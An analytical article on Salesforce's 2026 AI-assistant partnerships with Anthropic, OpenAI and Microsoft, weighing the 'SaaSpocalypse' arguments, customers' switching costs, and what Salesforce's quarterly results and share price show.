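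Salesforce has gone through the first two steps itself. CRN reported in 2025 that the company had cut its customer support staff by 4,000, to about 5,000. Over nine months, AI agents had handled 1.5 million support conversations, as many as the human staff. Benioff said people were still necessary because the models' accuracy only reached the 90% range. A customer that made the same cut would need licences for 44% fewer support employees.

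In sales, by contrast, Salesforce has been adding staff. Milano said in August that the company had almost 15,000 account executives and planned to hire another 1,200 by the end of the year. If customers behave the same way, they will drop seats in support and may add some in sales.

The growth in seats is the most relevant evidence Benioff cited against this argument, but he didn't say how much they had grown, and seat numbers react slowly. An employer that signed a three-year contract in 2025 will probably keep paying for the same licences until 2028, even if it needs fewer of them next year. Longer contracts lengthen this delay, but they are also mild evidence in Benioff's favour, since a company that expected to halve its sales team would be foolish to commit for longer. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he was still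 calling seats "durable" in December 2026.

Salesforce can also lose seats without losing revenue. Milano put the premium for the higher editions at 60% to 80%. Suppose Maria's employer has 100 sellers on the $195 edition and pays $234,000 a year. If it upgrades them at a 60% premium, each seat costs $312 a month, and 75 sellers would bring Salesforce $280,800 a year. The bill would return to about its old level at 63 sellers. At an 80% premium, it would do so at 56 sellers, a cut of 44%, the same percentage by which Salesforce cut its own support staff.

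But a customer can only make that upgrade once, and agents may go on taking over more of the work for years. After that, Salesforce would have to make up the difference by charging for what agents do, and it had not yet set prices for much of that work. Milano said that customers who had started using Salesforce's agents were already spending about twice as much with it on average. That is encouraging for Salesforce, but the first companies to adopt agents may have been expanding anyway.

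The 435% rise in AI companies' spending is weak evidence here because these companies are hiring quickly. A firm that went from 100 licences to 535 at the same price would spend 435% more even if each person relied on the software no more than before. An insurer with a stable workforce, wondering how many support staff it will need once it has agents, is in a different position.

### Building software instead of renting it

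Another argument is that companies will write their own software. AI coding tools let a few people build in days what used to take a team months. Once building and running a program costs less than subscribing to one, a company can cancel its subscription, or threaten to cancel and ask for a discount. According to Fortune, Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar, who run Palantir, said on an earnings call in early February that AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that it threatened to make many SaaS companies irrelevant. Palantir sells software that companies use to build their own applications, so it would gain if Karp and Sankar were right.

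A common reply is that "code alone was never a real moat", a phrase from the headline of *A scary SaaS selloff changes the calculus for startups and private markets* (Garfinkle, 2026). On this view, Salesforce's customers could always have hired programmers to write a customer database, but they paid Salesforce partly to keep it secure, fix it, manage access and connect it to their other systems. AI makes the code cheaper, but a company that builds its own CRM is still responsible for all of this.

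Benioff's evidence about AI companies supports this argument much better. Anthropic buys its CRM instead of writing one, and so does Replit, whose product lets people create apps by describing them. Their engineers may have more valuable things to do, but most ordinary companies have fewer engineers to spare, so they probably have the same reason to buy.

Salesforce also had a customer speak about this on the August call. David Friedberg, a host of the *All-In* podcast, runs Ohalo, a plant-breeding company. He had used AI to build a CRM over a weekend, but quickly realized how much work maintenance, accounts and security would take. Ohalo was already struggling to adapt a Salesforce competitor's CRM. One employee then set up Salesforce in under a month, with help from Claude and the coding tool Cursor.

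Friedberg is a friend of Benioff's and described Ohalo as one of Salesforce's smallest customers, so his story is limited evidence. It is also less favourable to Salesforce than its inclusion on the call suggests. He said that Ohalo had dropped all its "vertical" software, which is designed for a single industry, and now builds those tools itself. He still expected a smaller SaaSpocalypse for that kind of product. Salesforce also sells industry versions of its software, including one for life sciences that had more than 140 customers. And if one person with Claude can move a company onto Salesforce in a month, moving a small company off it may be just as quick.

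Low attrition is a reasonable answer to the prediction that customers will cancel, but a weaker one to the worry about discounts, because a customer that threatens to leave and gets a lower price still counts as retained. The growth in premium bookings suggests that many customers were paying more, but Benioff gave no figures for what the rest were paying.

### The assistant in front and the database behind

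The argument closest to Claudeforce accepts that companies will go on needing a customer database. It holds that they will care less and less whose it is:

1. Employees do their work in an AI assistant.
2. They stop learning the database's screens and stop noticing which program holds the records.
3. The assistant can connect to competing databases through the same protocol, so a company can change supplier without retraining its staff.
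4. The suppliers have to compete on price, and the assistant's maker keeps more of what customers spend.

Salesforce in Claude deliberately takes the first step. When Nuñez asked whether this would make Salesforce less important, Stokes said the company was not seeing that. "The value of Salesforce is not in our UI [user interface] itself," he said. He said it was in customers' data and the "encoded workflows and business practices" they had built over years. He also said he used Salesforce more than ever, because Claude had taken over the clicking.

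He has a good point that the workflows are hard to replace. Maria's employer could switch to HubSpot, and Claude would connect to it. But someone would first have to work out which of the old approval rules still mattered, and in a twenty-year-old system, nobody may remember why many of them exist. They would then have to rebuild the rules, decide again who may see which accounts, and check that the December forecast came out the same.

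AI could make this cheaper as well, as it apparently did with the migration that Salesforce's engineers finished in 13 days. A large bank's CRM would be much harder to replace than Ohalo's, but Claude could read the old rules and draft new ones. The more of that work Claude can do reliably, the easier it will be for customers to leave Salesforce, even with their practices encoded in its software.

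Stokes's reply also leaves open how much customers will pay for a database they never look at. Benioff's distinction between probabilistic and deterministic systems is a good reason for a company to keep its customer records in a system with fixed rules, but HubSpot and Microsoft sell such systems too.

The sixfold rise in agents' use of Salesforce doesn't support Benioff on this point, because agents would also use Salesforce more if people were switching from its interface to AI assistants. The rise may also have begun from a low level, since Benioff gave no starting figure and Salesforce had launched Headless 360 only a few months earlier. He would need to show that customers whose employees work mainly in Claude pay Salesforce at least as much as before.

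Anthropic's own sales team illustrates both positions. It relies on Salesforce for its records but reaches them almost entirely through Claude, so its sellers would have much less to relearn than most sellers if Anthropic ever changed databases.

Benioff, by contrast, expects customers to stop noticing the model. He compares it to the chip in a data centre, which nobody can name, and says "the highest level of value is at the application layer". Salesforce has accordingly opened its platform to assistants besides Claude, which makes it harder for any one of them to control access to its customers. He and the sceptics could both be right. If companies can easily replace both the assistant and the database, Anthropic and Salesforce will each have to compete on price.

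### Analysts for and against

Many analysts thought the sell-off had gone too far. Struta (2026) quotes one view that investors were assuming a near-term "doomsday scenario" that was "extremely overblown", partly because customers are cautious about where they put their data. Banks' and hospitals' requests to Anthropic reflect the same caution, which would delay the changes predicted in all three of the sceptics' arguments. The objection is weaker over ten years than over two, because companies were once wary of putting customer records in Salesforce's cloud and later became comfortable doing so.

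Dubach reports a more general objection from Vivek Arya of Bank of America. Investors were selling shares in the big cloud companies because spending on AI might earn poor returns, while also selling software shares because AI might be good enough to replace the products. Dubach concludes that "both cannot be true". Chase (2026) asked why, if AI companies were about to disrupt the entire software industry, shares in the cloud companies that had invested in them early weren't rising.

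Arya's objection is good evidence that some of the selling was panic, but the two fears are compatible. If several companies offered equally capable models and undercut each other until AI was very cheap, software companies would lose business to it, while the companies that paid for the data centres would earn little. Most of the benefit would go to customers. Some of the expected winners had also already done very well. Advisor Perspectives notes that an index of chip companies had more than tripled since the end of 2022, while the IGV software fund had gained 61%.

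Forrester sees a future for Salesforce behind the assistant. Its analysts describe Salesforce as positioning itself as "a governed system of action" that other companies' agents can use while it enforces permissions and rules. They think other business applications will follow the same pattern. On this view, sceptics are right that the screens will matter less but wrong that only storage will remain. When Salesforce blocks Maria's request for a 25% discount, it performs a check that would be expensive for her employer to get wrong. As more agents change a company's records, the company has more reason to pay for reliable checks.

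Selland (2026) makes the most persuasive case against Benioff in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*. He argues that a recovery in software shares does not refute the prediction that AI will replace business software, because sceptics were early and picked the wrong target first. AI labs are now competing with personal productivity programs, because a single employee can decide to replace one and lose little by switching. Systems that hold a company's official records, such as Salesforce and Workday, are safer for now, but he expects them to lose ground "one workflow at a time".

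At Maria's company, this might begin with sellers keeping their call notes in Claude and copying only a summary into Salesforce. A year later, the sales manager might have Claude produce the forecast, and after that, marketing might use Claude to rank new leads. The company would still have 100 Salesforce seats, so the change would not show up in attrition or seat numbers. But it would be using less of what it paid for, and at the next renewal it might ask why it needed the $550 edition.

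Selland's argument is hard to disprove because he sets no date by which a system like Salesforce should have lost a given amount of business. He was also defending his own prediction from about six months earlier. Still, his argument is compatible with every figure Benioff gave in August. Renewals by customers who upgraded to get Claudeforce would be a fairer test. If Selland is right, many of them should move back to cheaper editions while keeping most of their seats.

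## The same access for ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot

Salesforce had opened AIforce to other companies' agents from the start, so Claudeforce did not give Anthropic exclusive access to Salesforce's records. Salesforce announced Copilotforce with Microsoft on 17 November 2026 and ChatGPTforce with OpenAI on 2 December. Each includes a plugin much like the one for Claude.

Salesforce had a test version of a ChatGPT app some time before it had a plugin for Claude. On 14 October 2025, the day of the Anthropic deal for regulated industries, Salesforce (2025) also announced that its apps would be available in ChatGPT. Constellation Research's *Salesforce expands OpenAI, Anthropic partnerships, eyes Agentforce everywhere* called this a "nice hedge", since Salesforce was betting on Slack as the place where employees would use agents. The test version, released after the announcement, let sellers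 look up leads and update deals.

### Copilotforce

Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also works inside office programs such as Outlook and Teams. The new plugin, Salesforce in Copilot, went into public preview on the day of the announcement with at least 38 sales skills, according to overfeed.news' *Microsoft and Salesforce Launch Copilotforce, Tie Customer Data into Microsoft AI* (2026). Sellers can use it to review their pipeline or write a follow-up after a call. A separate integration, which shows customer information inside Teams conversations, was still in a pilot.

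The two companies also connected their data products. A firm can now analyse data held in Microsoft's storage from within Salesforce without copying it. The reverse was in preview.

Microsoft is a more awkward partner for Salesforce than Anthropic because it sells a competing CRM, Dynamics 365. Microsoft had also connected Copilot to Salesforce before Copilotforce existed. In March 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced two sales agents that worked with both CRMs. TechTarget noted that Benioff was openly disparaging Copilot at the time. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Sales* (2026), a notice to administrators, set 15 June 2026 for the full release of Dynamics skills in Copilot Cowork, five months before Salesforce's skills reached public preview.

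### ChatGPTforce and dots

The ChatGPT plugin covers more of a company's work than the other two. OpenAI names eight skills on the plugin's page and lists "52 more", 60 in all. The skills cover sales, marketing and revenue operations, which includes pricing a deal and getting the quote approved. One of the eight, account-plan, has the same name as a skill in the Claude plugin, so Salesforce has probably reused some of its work.

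Suppose the grocery chain asks Maria to add a second warehouse to the deal. She could tell ChatGPT by voice, perhaps from her car, and it would look up the products and prices in Salesforce, revise the quote and send it for approval.

OpenAI's dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations, differ more from what Claudeforce offers. In the December release, Salesforce gives the example of a dot that watches an employee's key accounts. If a customer's support problem becomes critical before a meeting, the dot updates the employee's briefing and shares it in Slack. It asks the employee when it needs a decision. In the Claude plugin, Maria gets a pipeline review only when she asks for one.

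Dots also complicate permissions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI expands Salesforce partnership to add workflows, dots and new plugins* (2026) says teams can give work to dots in shared Slack channels. Salesforce can check what a dot may fetch on Maria's behalf, but it can't check who reads the channel. If the dot posts her customer's payment history there, Tom will see it even though he couldn't open the record.

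Unlike Claudeforce, ChatGPTforce also covers advertising. Companies can send OpenAI information about online or in-store purchases to better target their ads in ChatGPT.

Salesforce did include an outside customer in the release, the consultancy West Monroe. Its chief information officer, Kevin Rooney, says automated weekly reporting with ChatGPTforce saves more than 13,000 hours a year, or about 250 hours a week. He was speaking on launch day, so the annual figure is probably a projection. He also says one prompt found $24 million of open deals where executives' time could help, but he doesn't say whether any closed.

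### The three plugins compared

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments | Sales | Sales, marketing, revenue operations | Sales |
| Skills | 37 | 60 | At least 38 |
| Voice | None announced for the plugin | Yes | None announced for the plugin |
| Agents that work unprompted | None announced for the plugin | Dots | None announced for the plugin |
| Availability | Beta since 15 September 2026 | Beta since 2 December 2026, according to OpenAI | Public preview since 17 November 2026 |
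| Permissions | The seller's own; the seller approves changes | The user's own, with the company's existing approvals | Salesforce's for customer data, Microsoft's for messages and documents; the user confirms changes |

The skill counts are a poor measure of quality, because Salesforce could split one long skill into three short ones. The gap between Claude and Copilot is negligible for sales alone.

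All three plugins depend on Salesforce to enforce the customer's rules. According to Wheatley, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, Desiree Motamedi, told reporters that existing permissions and workflows "carry through". Copilotforce has the most explicit approval step. In *微軟結盟Salesforce推Copilotforce 整合雙方AI與CRM資料*, 葉 (2026) writes that users must manually confirm any change Copilot makes to a CRM record, and that the company's validation rules still apply.

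Accounts of the ChatGPT plugin differ on how finished it is. OpenAI calls it a beta, according to overfeed.news, and so does EconoTimes' *OpenAI and Salesforce Expand Partnership With ChatGPT Workflows* (2026). Salesforce's release describes what employees "can" do with the plugin, and articles that use Salesforce's name for the deal, such as Gadgets Magazine's *SALESFORCE AND OPENAI LAUNCH CHATGPTFORCE TO BRING CRM INTO CHATGPT* (2026), report that it is "available now". Both can be true, since customers can use an open beta. But a buyer who reads only "available now" might not realise that the software could still change and may come with weaker guarantees.

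OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says dots are already available worldwide on most paid plans and on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. A company on ChatGPT Enterprise should therefore decide what dots may do in Salesforce before it connects the plugin.

### What Claude has kept

Claude appears to have kept its default position in Slack, Agentforce Vibes and Agentforce Coworker, and it still runs inside Salesforce's trust boundary. OpenAI says Salesforce is building more products with OpenAI's models, but those products do not replace Claude.

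Some of these privileges are worth less than they were in August. Claude Tag now has a close competitor in Slack, where employees can message a dot, add it to a channel and assign it work. Salesforce also plans to add voice to Slackbot in early 2027, according to Gadgets Magazine. The feature is part of ChatGPTforce, so OpenAI seems likely to supply the voice model, which would make Slackbot depend on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

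Anthropic's position as a supplier to Salesforce's own staff has also weakened somewhat. EconoTimes reports that Salesforce now plans to extend ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the same developers and office workers to whom it promised Claude in August. Claude Code may remain the engineers' default, but they will also have Codex, and Salesforce will be able to compare the two on its own work.

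### Claude and other CRM systems

Anthropic is also free to work with Salesforce's competitors. Claude already connects to HubSpot, and any other CRM maker can connect its product by building an MCP server. Futurum Group's *Salesforce Bets the Platform on Headless 360* lists the MCP plans of Microsoft, SAP and ServiceNow among the things to watch in late 2026.

A connector may come without ready-made sales skills, but a skill is only text, and much of a good pipeline review is the same in any CRM. Maria's employer could probably adapt an existing skill for HubSpot in an afternoon by changing the names of the fields and operations.

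Copilot is the clearest example of one assistant working with rival CRMs. In *Sales agent*, JStrauss (2025) announced a Microsoft agent that sellers could use with either Salesforce or Dynamics 365. A company that already has Copilot can therefore get quotes from both Salesforce and Microsoft, knowing that its sellers will keep the same assistant whichever CRM it picks.

### Which supplier is easier to replace

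Several assistants can now use the same CRM, and one assistant can work with several CRMs, so assistant makers and CRM makers both have to compete with their rivals for customers. A supplier's bargaining power therefore depends largely on how much it costs a customer to leave. A supplier can charge more than an equally good rival, but by no more than that cost.

Suppose Maria's employer, which has 100 sellers, replaces Claude with ChatGPT and keeps Salesforce. The company's records, permissions and discount rules stay where they are, but it has to review the new supplier's security, connect the plugin, rewrite any custom skills and train its sellers. If this takes 100 hours of administrators' time and two hours per seller, at a hypothetical $60 an hour, the switch costs $18,000, or $5 per seller per month over a three-year contract. If Claude costs over $5 more per seller per month than an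 equally good ChatGPT, the company saves money by switching.

If the company instead keeps Claude and replaces Salesforce, it has to move its records and rebuild its rules, and it may have to pay for both CRMs while it checks that the new one works. If switching cost a hypothetical $500,000, that would be about $139 per seller per month over three years. Salesforce could charge up to that much more than an equally good competitor before switching would save the company money over that period.

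These figures are invented, and a ten-person firm could move for much less, as Ohalo's experience suggests. But they help show which part of the sceptics' case matters most. If working in Claude saves each seller ten hours of learning a new CRM's screens, the cost of leaving Salesforce falls by $60,000, to $440,000. If AI then halves the cost of moving the records and rebuilding the rules, it falls by another $220,000, and Salesforce's room to charge more drops to about $61 per seller per month. So Salesforce is probably threatened less by customers working in someone else's assistant than by AI that makes migration cheaper.

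The evidence so far fits the view that assistants are the easier part to replace. Copilot's plugin appeared only nine weeks after Claude's entered beta, and ChatGPT's followed two weeks later with marketing skills that Claude's still lacked. Salesforce has also charged for access through more than one assistant. According to *Salesforce launches Agentforce in ChatGPT to head off homegrown MCP servers*, the earlier ChatGPT app required an Agentforce add-on or the expensive Agentforce 1 Edition, but worked with any edition of ChatGPT. Salesforce could therefore sell an upgrade to a customer who paid OpenAI nothing extra.

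That article's title also suggests a limit on Salesforce's power. Customers were building their own connections to AI assistants, so Salesforce could hardly have promised Anthropic exclusive access even if it had wanted to. It also can't charge much for a ready-made plugin if a customer's programmers can build an adequate one, though it can still charge for the calls that either version makes.

Microsoft is the assistant maker best placed to pressure Salesforce. Accenture, a pilot customer for Copilotforce, has rolled out Copilot to more than 740,000 people but has only 55,000 Salesforce users. Most of its staff use Copilot without Salesforce, so Microsoft doesn't need Salesforce's cooperation to keep Accenture as a Copilot customer. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft also has its own CRM, Dynamics 365, which it could offer such a company at a discount.

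There is little sign yet that customers are using any of this to bargain. None of the companies has published figures on customers who switched assistants or CRMs because of the new plugins. Few have probably switched, since Copilotforce was less than three weeks old in early December and business software contracts often last for years. The discounts that customers with several connected assistants get when they renew would be better evidence, but suppliers rarely disclose them.

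Assistants may also become harder to replace. OpenAI says dots learn what matters to their users and how they like things done. After a year of following Maria's accounts, a dot might have learned that the grocery chain's buyer never answers email on Fridays, which nobody has written in Salesforce. If each seller needed 20 hours to teach a replacement such details, the cost of changing assistants in the example would rise from $18,000 to $138,000, or about $38 per seller per month. A company could avoid some of this by having its agents record what they learn in Salesforce, where any other assistant could read it, but it would then have to move those records too if it ever left Salesforce.

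## What Salesforce's results and share price show

If customers were dropping seats or forcing prices down, it would eventually show in Salesforce's accounts. Salesforce has published two sets of quarterly results since July, one on the afternoon it announced Claudeforce and the other on 2 December 2026. Its shares rose 22.6% the day after the first and fell about 10% in after-hours trading following the second. Acquisitions and investment gains raise the headline figures in both sets of results, so those figures are a poor guide to how the software business is doing.

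### The quarter announced with Claudeforce

In the three months to 31 July, Salesforce had revenue of $11.35 billion, 11% more than a year earlier. Its current remaining performance obligation (cRPO), the contracted revenue due within the next twelve months, rose 14% to $33.5 billion. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) from Agentforce and Data 360, which combines a customer's data from different systems, rose more than 210% to nearly $3.9 billion.

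None of this came from Claudeforce, because the quarter ended 26 days before the announcement.

Some of the growth came from Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce bought in late 2025. Informatica contributed $456 million of the quarter's revenue. Without it, revenue would have grown 6.4%, from $10.24 billion a year earlier to $10.89 billion.

The cRPO figure also includes Informatica's contracts, but Salesforce didn't give their value. If they made up 4% of cRPO, the same share as of revenue, cRPO would have grown by a little over 9% without them.

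Revenue from Salesforce's data products, which it reports as "Data 360, Headless Platform, and Other," rose 20% to $3.62 billion. Without Informatica's $440 million in subscriptions, it grew just under 6%.

The ARR figure is harder to correct. Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025) reports that ARR for Agentforce and Data 360 had reached nearly $1.4 billion by the autumn of 2025, just before Salesforce acquired Informatica. By April 2026 the figure was nearly $3.4 billion, and part of the increase may have come from the acquisition. In the July quarter, Salesforce also widened its definition of Agentforce ARR to include Slackbot, Headless 360 and its other AI products. Agentforce ARR rose from about $1.2 billion to more than $1.5 billion that quarter, partly, perhaps, because of the new definition.

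### Earnings of $5.90 a share, or $3.37

Salesforce's adjusted earnings, which leave out costs such as paying employees in shares and the write-down of acquisitions, were $5.90 a share. This appeared to beat the forecast of $3.27 by 80%.

Most of the difference came from Salesforce's investments in other companies. These investments gained $2.61 billion in value during the quarter, more than the software business's $2.33 billion operating profit under standard accounting rules. After tax, the gains added $2.53 a share to adjusted earnings. Without them, adjusted earnings would have been $3.37 a share, 3% above the forecast.

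Without investment gains, adjusted earnings per share were $3.37, 16% more than the $2.91 of a year earlier. That increase overstates how well the business did, because Salesforce had borrowed about $25 billion to buy back shares and had 15% fewer of them. Total adjusted profit, without the investment gains, fell by about 1%. Adjusted operating profit rose by $363 million, but quarterly interest costs rose by $406 million, from $67 million to $473 million.

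Wheatley credited the investment gain to Anthropic in August, but the $2.61 billion is the net result for all of Salesforce's holdings. Anthropic's part can be estimated from the balance sheet:

1. At the end of January, the stake in Anthropic was worth about $1.7 billion.
2. At the end of July, it made up about 45% of an $11.32 billion portfolio, or $5.1 billion.
3. The stake therefore grew by about $3.4 billion in six months.
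4. Salesforce spent $1.28 billion on investments of all kinds in that time. Even if all of it went into Anthropic, the other $2.1 billion came from a rise in the value of the shares.

That is two-thirds of the $3.17 billion net gain on the portfolio over the six months, and Anthropic's actual share is probably larger, since Salesforce is unlikely to have spent its whole investment budget on one company. Most of the gain from Anthropic probably came in the July quarter, because Anthropic's big funding round took place at the end of May. Anthropic therefore affected Salesforce's profit mainly as an investment in the results that accompanied Claudeforce.

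### The 22.6% rise on 27 August

Salesforce published the Claudeforce release three minutes after its results, so investors were reacting to both when regular trading resumed the next morning. Minute-by-minute prices from the evening wouldn't separate the two reactions either, because traders were still reading the results when the Claudeforce release came out.

In other good news that day, cRPO growth rose from 13% to 14%, adjusted for exchange rates. Robin Washington, the finance chief, said that growth in net new annual order value, roughly the yearly value of new business after cancellations, was the strongest in four years. Some investors may also have reacted to the $5.90 before checking where it came from.

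The revenue forecast is a less likely explanation. Salesforce raised its forecast for the year by $200 million, but attributed only $100 million of extra revenue to its existing business, about 0.2% of the annual total. It expected two acquisitions, Fin and Contentful, to add $200 million and exchange rates to subtract $100 million. S&P Global described the new range as broadly in line with what analysts already expected.

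A 22.6% rise is large for news of this size. It makes more sense if investors had been expecting a decline, as the analyst John DiFucci suggested on the call, because then even stable results would be a relief. Claudeforce could plausibly also have reassured investors by making Anthropic look more like a partner than a threat, but the share price can't show how much of the rise was due to it.

Comparing Salesforce with other software shares could help estimate how much of its rise was specific to the company. If a software fund had risen 5% that day, for example, about 17.6 points of Salesforce's rise would remain to be explained. But good news from Salesforce can also lift its competitors' shares, so subtracting their gains may remove part of the news's effect. The remainder would still combine the effects of the results and Claudeforce.

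Salesforce announced ChatGPTforce, another partnership with a leading AI company, alongside its December results. Revenue growth was higher than in August, but the shares fell. The comparison is rough, since it rests on only two announcements and a third plugin was less of a surprise than the first, but it suggests that such a deal does not move the shares much when investors dislike the forecast.

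### The quarter reported on 2 December

Revenue for the three months to 31 October was $11.63 billion, up 13% and above the $11.47 billion that analysts had expected, according to Wheatley. Xinhua reports that Informatica contributed $470 million. Without it, revenue grew just under 9%. Fin also joined Salesforce during the quarter, and Contentful was due to join in the same period. Salesforce expected $200 million from the two by January. If half of that fell in this quarter, revenue excluding all three companies grew about 8%.

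That is an improvement on 6.4%, and Salesforce had told investors in August to expect faster growth in the second half of the year. But there is no sign that Claudeforce caused the improvement.

| | Quarter to 31 July | Quarter to 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.35 billion, up 11% | $11.63 billion, up 13% |
| Growth without Informatica | 6.4% | Just under 9% |
| cRPO | $33.5 billion, up 14% | $33.6 billion, up 14% |
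| Adjusted earnings per share | $5.90 | $4.14 |
| The same without investment gains | $3.37 | About $3.70 (estimate) |
| Free cash flow | $1.1 billion, up 81% | $1.5 billion, down 33% |

The estimate of $3.70 starts from the adjusted operating margin of 36.4% given in Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's filing. It assumes that interest, other income and the tax rate stayed the same as in the previous quarter. The same method gives exactly $3.37 for July. If the estimate is about right, investment gains added roughly 40 cents a share, and Salesforce would have comfortably beaten the $3.44 that analysts expected even without them.

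Salesforce's net income under standard accounting rules fell 2.5%, but earnings per share rose 13% because the buyback left far fewer shares.

Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and spending on equipment, was also well below the $1.94 billion that Wheatley says analysts expected. Interest on the new debt is a likely cause. Companies usually pay bond interest twice a year, so a single quarter can include six months of interest. The fall may have little to do with how well Salesforce's software is selling.

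Next quarter's earnings will also need careful reading because they may include a gain on Salesforce's stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and at the offering price, the stake was worth around $7 billion, up from $5.1 billion in July. If the price holds until the end of January, the gain could add well over a dollar to adjusted earnings per share. Salesforce's forecasts exclude such gains.

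### Why the forecast disappointed investors

For the quarter to January 2027, Salesforce forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion, which would be growth of 8% to 10%, down from 13%. Most of the slowdown is because Salesforce will have owned Informatica for about a year. Constellation Research reported on 3 December 2025 that the purchase had just closed, so the quarter that ended in January 2026 already included at least two months of Informatica's revenue. Informatica will therefore add much less to growth from now on.

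Without the remaining effect of Informatica and about $100 million for Fin and Contentful, forecast growth is around 7% or 8%, close to the October quarter's 8%.

Analysts had expected $12.34 billion, about $125 million more than the middle of Salesforce's forecast range. The anniversary of the Informatica purchase doesn't explain the gap, because analysts knew when Salesforce had bought the company.

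Salesforce had in effect lowered its own fourth-quarter forecast too. In August, the middle of its revenue range for the year was $46.25 billion. Subtracting revenue for the first two quarters and the middle of the third-quarter forecast left $12.31 billion for the fourth quarter. In December, the middle of the fourth-quarter range was about $12.22 billion, nearly $100 million lower. Salesforce still raised its annual forecast by $75 million, because third-quarter revenue had been $170 million above the middle of its range.

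Salesforce expects exchange rates to cost it around $50 million, which could account for about half of the cut. Customers may also have signed some deals in October that Salesforce had expected in November, which would move revenue between quarters without changing the total. The cut is less than 1% of quarterly revenue, which is too small to show that AI is taking customers away.

Salesforce also expects cRPO growth to fall, from 14% to 9%. Much of that drop is again due to Informatica, whose contracts were already included in cRPO in January 2026. But analysts expected 11% growth, and the two-point gap is about $700 million of contracted revenue, based on the January 2026 total of $35.1 billion. For anyone worried about Salesforce's customers, the cRPO forecast is more troubling than the revenue forecast, because cRPO reflects new contracts and renewals sooner.

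Acquisitions will also complicate the next year's figures. Salesforce has agreed to buy Braze, a marketing technology company, for about $5.6 billion and Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion.

### The shares in early December

Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% on the evening of 2 December. AktienCheck's German report *Kein Ende der Software-Sorgen* (2026) gives a price of $181.52 before trading on 4 December, down 0.74%, which implies a close of about $182.87 on 3 December.

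Published figures conflict on how much of the after-hours fall lasted. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) puts the shares about 27% down for the year. *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year* (Jadeja, 2026) was written on the morning of 4 December, and *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* (Lange, 2026) that evening. If the shares were 27% down before the results, going to 30% down would be a further drop of only about 4%, so they would have recovered much of the after-hours loss. If the 27% already included that loss, they had recovered none of it.

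Other news also affected prices. Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble* says investors on 3 December were worried about a new AI security risk and were watching Nvidia's chief executive testify in Congress. AktienCheck links the next morning's weakness partly to a report of poor revenue at OpenAI. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 2.6% that day.

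Jadeja notes that Salesforce has beaten earnings forecasts for seven quarters in a row, yet its shares have fallen more than 25% this year. Investors who fear AI mostly worry about revenue several years away, and a good quarter does little to ease that worry. They may also dislike the debt. Lange reports that a trader on CNBC took the opposite view and was buying because he thought Salesforce's AI business had barely started. Agentforce ARR was about 3% of the company's annual revenue by the last published figure, so it has room to grow.

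### From recurring revenue to a count of tasks

Investors can no longer follow that growth in dollars. According to Faisal, Salesforce had given a figure for Agentforce in each of the previous four quarters but left it out in December. That figure was annual recurring revenue (ARR), an estimate of what current subscriptions would bring in over a year, though it is usually described simply as revenue. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) instead uses the earlier figure of $3.9 billion for Agentforce and Data 360 combined.

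Salesforce now emphasises "Agentic Work Units", a count of tasks that its AI agents and features complete. It reported 7.2 billion for the October quarter, up 80% from 4 billion in the July quarter. When Salesforce first published the July figure beside ARR in August, it was 3.2 billion, but the company has since changed how it counts. Comparing 7.2 billion with the original July figure would give a rise of 125%.

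The count of 7.2 billion tasks doesn't measure what customers pay, so it is compatible with ARR growing as fast as tasks or not growing at all. Before the change, Agentforce had $1.5 billion of ARR and, on the restated count, was running 16 billion tasks a year. That is about nine cents of ARR per task. By October, it was running 28.8 billion tasks a year. If ARR had kept pace, it would have reached $2.7 billion. If ARR had not grown, ARR per task would have fallen to about five cents.

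The task count also leaves out what Salesforce pays for the language models that carry out the tasks, and whether the work was any good. An agent that updates the wrong deal and then corrects it may add more to the count than one that gets it right the first time. Tasks also vary in size. Maria's request for the deals most likely to slip could count as one task or several, depending on how Salesforce defines a task.

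Salesforce has not given a detailed public reason for dropping the figure, according to Faisal. Faisal's plausible explanation is that the company increasingly includes agents in the licences customers already buy, which makes it harder to say how much of the price is for AI. If Maria's employer pays $550 for a seat that includes agents, any split of that price between the agents and the rest is partly arbitrary.

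Faisal credits the news site Semafor with noticing the change first and with observing that companies usually stop publishing a number when it no longer helps their story. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect Salesforce of this. Benioff had told investors in August that ARR for the company's AI and data products was "about to cross $4 billion", which would have taken growth of only about 3%. If ARR had passed that mark, December was the obvious time to announce it. But bundling was a problem whether the figure was rising or falling, and the omission doesn't prove that Agentforce was bringing in less.

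Salesforce also published some other signs of demand. Bookings of AI products rose 180% from a year earlier, and Slackbot passed two million monthly users, double the number Benioff gave in August. Only the bookings figure concerns money, and without a starting amount, the increase could be $100 million or $1 billion.

### What the figures show about seats

Salesforce doesn't publish the number of seats it sells. The closest substitute is a revenue line called Agentforce Apps, which covers its sales, service, marketing and e-commerce software, Slack, and some usage charges. It brought in $7.19 billion in the July quarter, up 8%, compared with growth of 7% both in the previous quarter and a year earlier. These growth rates are adjusted for exchange rates, and there is no sign in them that the seat business is shrinking.

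Revenue on this line could grow without more seats, though. By Miguel Milano's account in August, 5% of sales and service users had moved to higher editions, and they were paying 60% to 80% more. Those upgrades would add 3% to 4% to revenue from all sales and service users. If most of them happened in the past year, about half of the growth would have come from new seats, price rises, Slack and usage charges combined. The number of seats may be growing slowly, as Benioff's remarks imply, but revenue would look much the same if it were flat.

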